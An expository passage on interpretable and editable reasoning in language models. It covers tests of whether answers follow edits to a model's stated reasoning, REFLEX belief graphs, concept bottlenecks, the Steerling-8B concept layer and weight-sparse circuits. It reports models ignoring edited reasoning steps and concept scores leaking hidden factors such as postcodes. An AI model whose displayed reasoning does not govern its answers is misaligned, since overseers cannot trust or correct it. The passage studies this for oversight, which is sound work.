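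Hippo's passages are readable units, but its tree records each passage's topic, not the premises that support it. If a user deletes a passage about the budget, Hippo doesn't list the later passages that relied on it. The answer also may not reflect the edit, since the model can still read the original question and reason from that.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, measured how often answers follow such edits. They chose tasks in which the intermediate structure fully determines the answer. In one, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in six to eight true-or-false items, each worth a fixed number of points, and then gives the total. The researchers changed some of the items and asked for the total again. If C is the rule that turns a structure m into an answer, a model passes only if

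C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*,

where y is its answer before the edit, m* is the edited structure and y* is its answer afterwards.

In a fact-checking task, 12 open models gave answers that agreed with their own structures 72 per cent of the time on average, but passed both parts of the test only 49 per cent of the time. The average gap was between 18 and 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. The largest model, with 235 billion weights, did especially badly at tracing a short computer program and predicting its output. Its answers matched its own traces in 74 per cent of cases but passed both parts in only 16 per cent.

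This model could probably work out the output from the program itself. When the researchers put a wrong value in its trace, ignoring the edit gave the right output for the real program. That is sensible in a programmer's assistant, but a doctor who edits a checklist usually knows something the model doesn't. The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which is the opposite of what a user needs. The corrections all involved cases the model had first got wrong, though, so they may have been harder. Somov and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning mode in models that had one, so the figures may not apply to models that reason at length.

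An edit to a reasoning step can also change the answer to something the edit doesn't imply. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore proposes to count a step as load-bearing only if changing it produces the answer the new step implies. The proposed test would also make the same kind of change at random places in the text, to measure how much disturbance alone affects the answer.

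### A belief graph above the model

If a separate program calculates the answer from the structure, the language model can't ignore an edit. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, an early system of this kind, built around a language model without changing its 11 billion weights.

REFLEX turns each option in a multiple-choice question into a statement and prompts the model for other statements that would together imply it. It then prompts the model to judge whether each of these is true and whether the inference holds, and to give its confidence in these judgments. REFLEX repeats the process for the new statements down to a fixed depth. It also adds the negation of every statement, a rule that exactly one of each such pair should be true, and a rule that at least one option must be right. The resulting belief graph averages more than 350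 nodes per question.

One question asked what heating ice does, and the correct option was that it leaves a puddle. The model rejected this option. But it also believed that heating ice melts it, that melting ice produces a puddle, and that these two statements imply the one it had rejected. To resolve such conflicts, a constraint solver looks for the combination of true and false labels with the lowest cost:

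cost = Σ confidence in each reversed belief + Σ confidence in each broken rule.

Suppose the model is 0.6 confident in rejecting the claim about the puddle, 0.9 confident in each of the other two beliefs and 0.8 confident in the rule. Keeping all three beliefs breaks the rule, which carries a penalty of 0.8. Giving up one of the two supporting beliefs carries a penalty of 0.9. Accepting the puddle claim carries the smallest penalty, 0.6, so the solver accepts it. REFLEX then discards any rules that still conflict with the chosen labels and bases its answer on what remains.

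Kassner and colleagues measured consistency by counting how often the system believed a rule's conclusion when it believed the premises. On three sets of questions, consistency rose from 86–88 per cent to 96–97 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4 to 79.9 per cent, from 74.0 to 75.0, and from 80.2 to 80.0, because the solver can spread errors as well as correct them. For example, the model wrongly believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed its correct belief that deltas cannot.

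REFLEX meets several of the requirements by design. Its units are sentences, its rules are explicit links, and the solver calculates the answer from them. Changes propagate differently than in Doyle's system, because the solver may give up a premise to keep a conclusion. A person who corrected a statement would have to give it a high confidence, or the solver might reverse the correction. In minimizing the total penalty, the solver could also change labels elsewhere in the graph that the person wanted to keep. Kassner and colleagues suggested letting people correct uncertain statements and keeping the graph between questions, but they left both for future work and did no formal user study.

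Missing rules are a greater weakness. In an analysis of 50 wrong answers, about 30 per cent involved one. REFLEX concluded, for example, that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung, because the graph lacked the rule that people have two and can live with one. Kassner and colleagues claim that the graph is faithful to the system as a whole, but make no claim about how the language model inside it reasons. The graph does not show why the model proposed these statements and not others.

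Even when the units are complete sentences, people may misread them. When asked which source could always provide fresh water, REFLEX rejected mountain glaciers because they will not always exist. In the question, "always" evidently had a less literal meaning.

### Causal graphs of a person's beliefs

GenMinds, the design that Li and colleagues propose for simulated residents and voters, takes its structure from interviews. A language model asks someone why they hold an opinion, for instance about surveillance cameras, and turns the replies into causal links. If the person says that transparency helps investigations, which reduces crime and makes the public safer, this becomes

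transparency → crime rate → public safety.

Each causal link has a confidence and a sign, which shows whether the cause raises or lowers the effect. The links from all of a person's answers form a network. When a simulated agent is given a new topic, it can reuse links that many people share.

To see how an opinion might change, the agent sets one concept to a new value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Setting transparency to "high" is different from learning that it is high. A city might publish rules for its cameras because residents already opposed the cameras, so the rules could be a sign of strong opposition. When the agent sets the value, it ignores whatever normally causes transparency and calculates only the effects.

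In the example by Li and colleagues, setting transparency to "high" lowers the probability of privacy concerns from 0.7 to 0.3 and the probability of opposition from 0.7 to 0.2. Anyone can check whether this makes sense. If opposition depended only on privacy concerns, its probability could fall by at most 0.4, so part of the 0.5 drop must have another cause, perhaps lower crime.

As proposed, GenMinds has identifiable units and explicit links, and a change affects only the units downstream of it. But its numbers are illustrative, and it reports no experiments. Its accompanying benchmark, RECAP, is also a plan. RECAP would compare an agent's graph with one from a real person's interview, check the agent's reasoning for consistency, and test whether its beliefs change sensibly when an assumption changes.

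In *HugAgent*, the same group (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) later tested how well existing systems predict such changes. They collected questionnaires and interviews from 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning. Models had to infer each person's current beliefs from the interview and predict how a new condition, such as keeping camera footage for only two days, would change that person's opinion. GPT-4o scored 74.7 per cent on current beliefs and 63.1 per cent on changes. When 13 participants answered again after two weeks, they matched their earlier answers about 85 per cent of the time on both tasks. Giving models more of the interview barely affected their predictions of changes.

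This supports the complaint that language models handle a changed assumption poorly. It doesn't show that GenMinds would do better, because the comparison included only language models, some with added memory or retrieval, and no GenMinds agent. The chatbot that conducted the interviews kept a causal graph of each person's beliefs, but used it to choose its next question, not to predict anything.

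A graph built from an interview also contains only the reasons people give. In Morris and colleagues' study of homes and films, fewer than half the participants fully described how they had combined the attributes. An agent could follow such a graph perfectly and still revise its position in ways the real person would not.

### Describing without governing

A critic could accept all seven requirements and still doubt that any graph attached to a language model will meet them, because the graph might describe the model's reasoning while something else determines the answer. Somov and colleagues show that this risk is real when the model itself has to derive the answer from the structure. They concluded that such structures influence the answer but don't reliably control it.

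Among the remedies tested, firmer instructions to follow the structure helped only a little, while training models to follow edits helped substantially. When the model passed the structure to an external tool that calculated the answer, most of the problem disappeared. Some of the original failures may therefore have been mistakes in adding up points rather than cases of a model bypassing its checklist.

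A tool or solver governs only the last step, however, so the loan model's bias about postcodes could still affect what it writes into the structure. But the structure makes the bias easier to find. An examiner can change only the postcode and see whether the model still writes the same statement about the debts. With an ordinary chain of thought, she would have to work out which of several paragraphs to compare. A more ambitious approach builds readable units into the model itself, with a layer of named concepts that its predictions have to pass through.

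### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods using more computing power had overtaken them each time. On this view, such methods will also overtake hand-made reasoning structures.

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people to write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred their own rules to more accurate ones the researchers supplied, and one said she became less logical the more she focused on accuracy. Many revised their rules several times but still struggled to reach satisfactory accuracy. They often didn't know where to set a threshold, such as the one for normal blood pressure.

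Chen and colleagues then built a system that combines such rules with training. It converts a person's rules into an equivalent neural network, adjusts the thresholds or rearranges the rules by training on data, and limits how far the result can depart from what the person wrote. It then shows the person the result as rules again. Because the rules become the network, an edit changes the model that makes the predictions. In a study with 43 participants, the system came close to the best achievable accuracy while staying near the users' original ideas, and it took them less time than editing by hand. But its data, unlike ordinary language, came in tables with named columns, such as the age of a house, so the units existed before training.

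Sutton's argument is mainly about who supplies the knowledge, and an editable structure doesn't require people to supply it. In REFLEX, people specified the format of the graph, but the language model wrote the statements and proposed the rules. Lean is stricter, since every proof has to follow rules that people laid down. Large models have become good at writing Lean proofs, so greater scale has made that structure more useful. But mathematicians had already agreed on what counts as a valid step, and there is no comparable agreement about loans or surgery.

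This reply doesn't address the economic side of the lesson. In the fact-checking task, models were right 82 per cent of the time without an intermediate structure, and REFLEX made its model barely more accurate. If a structure adds little accuracy, developers' main reason for using it has to be that people can correct it. If it reduces accuracy, competition will encourage developers to let the model bypass it.

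### Judgement that doesn't divide into statements

Much skilled judgement may not consist of statements. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, as when they recognise a face without being able to say how. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can name a symptom. If pressed for reasons, she may give plausible ones that played no part in her judgement, like the shoppers who cited quality to explain their choice among identical stockings.

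An editable structure can include such a judgement without breaking it down. "The nurse thinks she is getting worse" can be a premise, supported by how often the nurse has been right before. If the doctor learns that the nurse was looking at a different patient, she can retract the premise and see which conclusions depended on it. A language model's unexplained prediction could be included in the same way, supported by the model's record on similar cases. The structure would then show where an explanation is missing. Li and colleagues similarly want their graphs to show which beliefs are isolated or have little support.

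Weighing reasons against each other is harder to include. The five nodes show that a weak heart makes surgery risky, but not whether the risk is worth taking for a patient who will probably die within months without the operation. GenMinds would attach numbers to the links, but a doctor who can judge the case well may have no idea whether a link should be 0.3 or 0.5. One study participant, a film producer, said Hippo seemed "too logical" for a decision they were struggling with. In such cases the final weighing may have to remain a single node, which a person can overrule without being able to correct the reasoning inside it.

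## Language models trained with readable concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which a model's prediction has to pass. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) built such layers into image classifiers, including one that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. The first part of the model scores the X-ray on ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowing of the space between the bones. The second part calculates the grade from those ten scores alone.

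### Correcting a concept

To train such a model, the researchers need X-rays that radiologists have labelled with both the concepts and the grade. When they train the two parts together, they minimise

error in the grade + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts),

where λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ were zero, the middle layer could contain anything, and the model would be an ordinary network with one narrow layer.

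Suppose a simplified model has only two concepts, each scored from 0 to 3, and calculates

severity = 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs.

It scores a knee 2 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, so the severity is 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.6. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes that score to 0. The severity falls to 1.6, and the part due to narrowing stays the same. (The 0.5 describes how the model uses its score for spurs. It doesn't mean that removing a real spur would make the arthritis less severe.)

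Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the radiologists' labels. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Even without corrections, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The jointly trained model had an error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On a second task, identifying 200 species of bird using 112 attributes such as wing colour, the jointly trained model was less accurate than the ordinary network, getting 19.9 per cent of the photographs wrong compared with 17.5 per cent. The knee task may have been easier to fit into a bottleneck because radiologists use those same concepts to assign the grade.

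### When a score carries more than its name

A concept score can contain information that the concept's name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that models are prone to leakage when the part that makes the final prediction receives continuous scores instead of yes-or-no values.

Suppose a loan model has a concept called "large debts". It gives heavily indebted applicants from one postcode a score of 0.92 and those from another a score of 0.98. Anyone who reads either score will conclude that the applicant has large debts. But if the part of the model that makes the decision multiplies the score by 50 and rejects everyone above 48, it accepts the first group, at 46, and rejects the second, at 49. The postcode then determines the outcome, although the model has no concept for postcodes.

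Training for accuracy encourages leakage, because the second part can use anything in the scores that reduces its errors. Koh and colleagues also tried training the second part on the true labels instead of the first part's scores. Its training data then contains no differences like that between 0.92 and 0.98, so it can't learn to rely on them. This version misclassified 24.0 per cent of the birds, about four percentage points more than the jointly trained one. Joint training lets the model adjust its concepts to suit the task, so some of its extra accuracy may come from concepts that no longer quite match their names.

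Such concepts are also harder to correct. When Koh and colleagues set λ to only 0.01 in the knee model, replacing its concept scores with the true values made the grades slightly less accurate, because the second part had learned to use the model's own version of each concept, not the radiologists'.

The list of concepts may also be incomplete. Ten concepts may be enough to assess a knee, but a language model needs many more because it has to write about subjects as different as tax law and football. Developers can make up for missing concepts by adding a direct route from the input to the prediction. Correcting a concept may then have little effect on the prediction, because the direct route can carry the same concept.

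### A library of 33,732 concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion weights and a built-in concept layer. The researchers built it at the AI company Guide Labs. They first needed a suitable list of concepts, but found that none existed.

To make the concept library, they had a language model tag 44 million passages from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and they discarded groups whose tags didn't belong together. A language model then named the remaining groups and merged near-duplicates. The resulting library has 33,732 concepts, most of them topics, with a small number for things like tone. The researchers then trained a smaller model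 to label the training text, which had more than a trillion tokens.

Because a language model chose the names, the researchers checked whether people would recognise the concepts. They showed nine people lists of words typical of the passages for each of 100 concepts. People said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses and found them incoherent in 17 per cent. In a second test with 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the automatic names 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The automatic names therefore seem about as good as human ones, though some of the concepts themselves are unclear. Both tests concern the library, so they can't show whether the trained model uses a concept as its name suggests.

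### An exact sum

Steerling's concept layer sits between the last layer of the transformer and the step that scores every token in the vocabulary. It splits the final activations, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + e.

The first part, k, comes from the named concepts. Each concept has its own direction, which the model multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 showing how active the concept is. The second part, u, comes from about 100,000 more concepts that the model learns without labels during training. The residual, e, is whatever remains. The last step only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible token is also a sum of contributions from each concept and the residual.

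Suppose the token "espresso" gets a score of 5.0. The concept "coffee" might contribute 2.7 and "travel in Italy" 0.3, while the unnamed concepts contribute 1.4 and the residual 0.6.

The parts add up exactly to h because the residual is whatever remains, so they would add up even if every concept were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the decomposition would be "practically vacuous" if the model relied mostly on the residual. Their training therefore discourages reliance on the residual and penalises overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. To limit leakage, it also replaces the model's concept scores with the true labels, always at first and later about half the time.

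In Steerling-8B, the named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6 per cent of the contributions by size. In the "espresso" example, they contribute 4.4 out of 5.0, or 88 per cent. The figure would be the same if the named concepts contributed 0.4 and the unnamed ones 4.0, so a reader can't use it to work out how much of a prediction comes from named concepts.

People can try to name the other concepts afterwards. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated 2026), an article by the company's chief executive, mentions one concept for British spelling and another for the word "you" in six languages. But this is the same kind of work as labelling features in an ordinary model, work that named concepts were supposed to make unnecessary.

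### Turning a concept up or down

To make Steerling write about coffee, a program adds the direction for "coffee" to the activations in several layers. To suppress the concept, it pushes the activations the other way and lowers the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely. Subtracting the concept's contribution would also raise the scores of tokens that the concept makes less likely. When the researchers tried this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

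Late in the main phase of training, the researchers tested steering on 72 random concepts. A language model rated how strongly each concept appeared in the text and how good the text was, both from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59, which was better overall. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, which the researchers connect with rarer concepts. They concluded that the model had never learned to respond to steering, and added a steering phase to the next stage of training. Adebayo reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs reduced those outputs from 80 to 29 per cent.

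Steering differs from the radiologist's correction, in which she replaces a wrong finding with the right one and the grade changes accordingly. Most of Steerling's concepts are topics, so turning up "Rome" and "Eiffel Tower" would produce more text about both, but neither concept states that the tower is in Rome. An editable structure also needs explicit links from premises to conclusions, which a list of active topics doesn't provide.

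### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues measured what the concept layer costs by training four families of models. One family predicts the next token in the usual way. Another, like Steerling, fills in masked tokens within a block. The other two are the same designs with a concept layer. For each family, they trained models of several sizes at four levels of computing power, and the experiment as a whole spanned three orders of magnitude. They then fitted

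lowest loss = a × Cᵇ,

where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants. For next-token models, b was −0.060 without the concept layer and −0.070 with it. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplied the loss by about 0.87 and 0.85 respectively. For the models that fill in masked tokens, b was −0.053 and −0.072. The losses of the models with concepts thus fell slightly faster, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer has a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow with scale.

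One reason to expect this is that the library stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. The concept layer contains about 89 per cent of all the weights when the rest of the model is at its smallest, around 10 million weights, but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. However, the researchers point out that this puts the smallest models with concepts at an unusual disadvantage, so the faster improvement is partly recovery from a poor start.

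The fits are also unreliable for much larger models. For next-token models, they imply that the lowest possible loss is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. These limits should be about equal, because both kinds of model predict the same text and some of that text is unpredictable for any model. At least one of the estimates must therefore be far off. The fits were more accurate over a shorter range. From the smaller models, the researchers predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gave the right tokens roughly 10 per cent less probability than expected.

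Steerling-8B also came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This is good evidence that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but weaker evidence of how much the layer lowers performance, because the other models also differ in data and design. The comparison of four families isolates the layer's effect, but its models are smaller than Steerling, which is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

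### Does it become easier to read?

The most surprising claim by Madsen and colleagues is that models with concept layers become more interpretable as they grow. They measured:

- how accurately the model detects the named concepts in a passage;
- how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap;
- how much of the prediction comes from concepts of either kind instead of the residual;
- how well the tokens that a named concept most favours match its name, as rated by a language model.

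All four measures improved with more computation, both for next-token models and for models that fill in masked tokens. Training directly encourages the first three, so we would expect larger models to do better on them, just as they do better at predicting text. The fourth is more informative because training does not directly reward it. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5.

All of these measures could miss leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. That concept could still favour words about sport and appear in the right passages. A direct test would be to change only the gender of the people in a passage and see whether the score for "sports" changes.

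In the final third of Steerling's main training run, the named and unnamed concepts began to overlap much more. The researchers traced this mainly to settings that masked too much of the text and relied too heavily on the model's own concept scores. All of these results come from the company that built the model, but it has released the weights, so other researchers can run the test for leakage and check the other results.

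### Before the final sum

The concept layer comes after the whole transformer, so it can show which concepts supported a token but not how the model arrived at those concepts. If asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Steerling might show that a concept for Texas raised the score of "Austin". It wouldn't show how Dallas activated Texas, or whether earlier layers had also linked Dallas directly to Austin, as happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

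Steerling offers a better way to find out which parts of the input mattered. Ordinary language models are not trained on text with words missing, so if an examiner removes a word to test its influence, the output may change because of the gap itself. Steerling was trained to fill in masked tokens, so an examiner could mask the postcode in a loan application and compare the outputs. This would show the postcode's influence, but not the steps by which it affected the result.

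### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the steps of a model's computation readable. They limited the connections inside the network rather than choosing concepts in advance. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank during training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one concept across many other neurons.

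The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, the model did much worse on that task, which is good evidence that the model used the circuit.

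In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. The model uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark to write. A person can follow the whole inference in this circuit, which Steerling's final sum doesn't allow.

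Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and the test confirmed this. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label for a neuron. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

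Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Better training methods and software could reduce some of this, but Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also did other work.

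Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. If this works for more complex behaviour, a small readable model could help explain a large one, but so far they have tried it only on two simple tasks.

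### What transparency costs

Gao and colleagues found that setting more weights to zero in a sparse model of a given size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. When they made the model wider and kept the same number of nonzero weights, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. Flexibility and transparency therefore trade off at a fixed model size, but a larger model can have more of both.

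Steerling's concept layer takes away little of the model's ability, partly because it requires much less of the computation to be readable. The transformer can still compute its final activations in any way that works, and the unnamed concepts and the residual carry whatever the named concepts miss. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual, so that everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts, but the model lost enough ability that they restored it. The knee classifier had no such loss, even though all the information had to pass through ten named concepts. The loss therefore depends on how well the available concepts fit the task, as well as on how much of the computation has to be readable.

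These results are evidence against the idea that any readable structure must make a flexible model much worse, but they don't show that a model with readable intermediate steps can be practical to train. Steerling's main training run took about 21 days on 320 processors. If a sparse model of the same ability needed 100 times as much computation, which is the lower of Gao and colleagues' two figures, training it on the same processors would take nearly six years.
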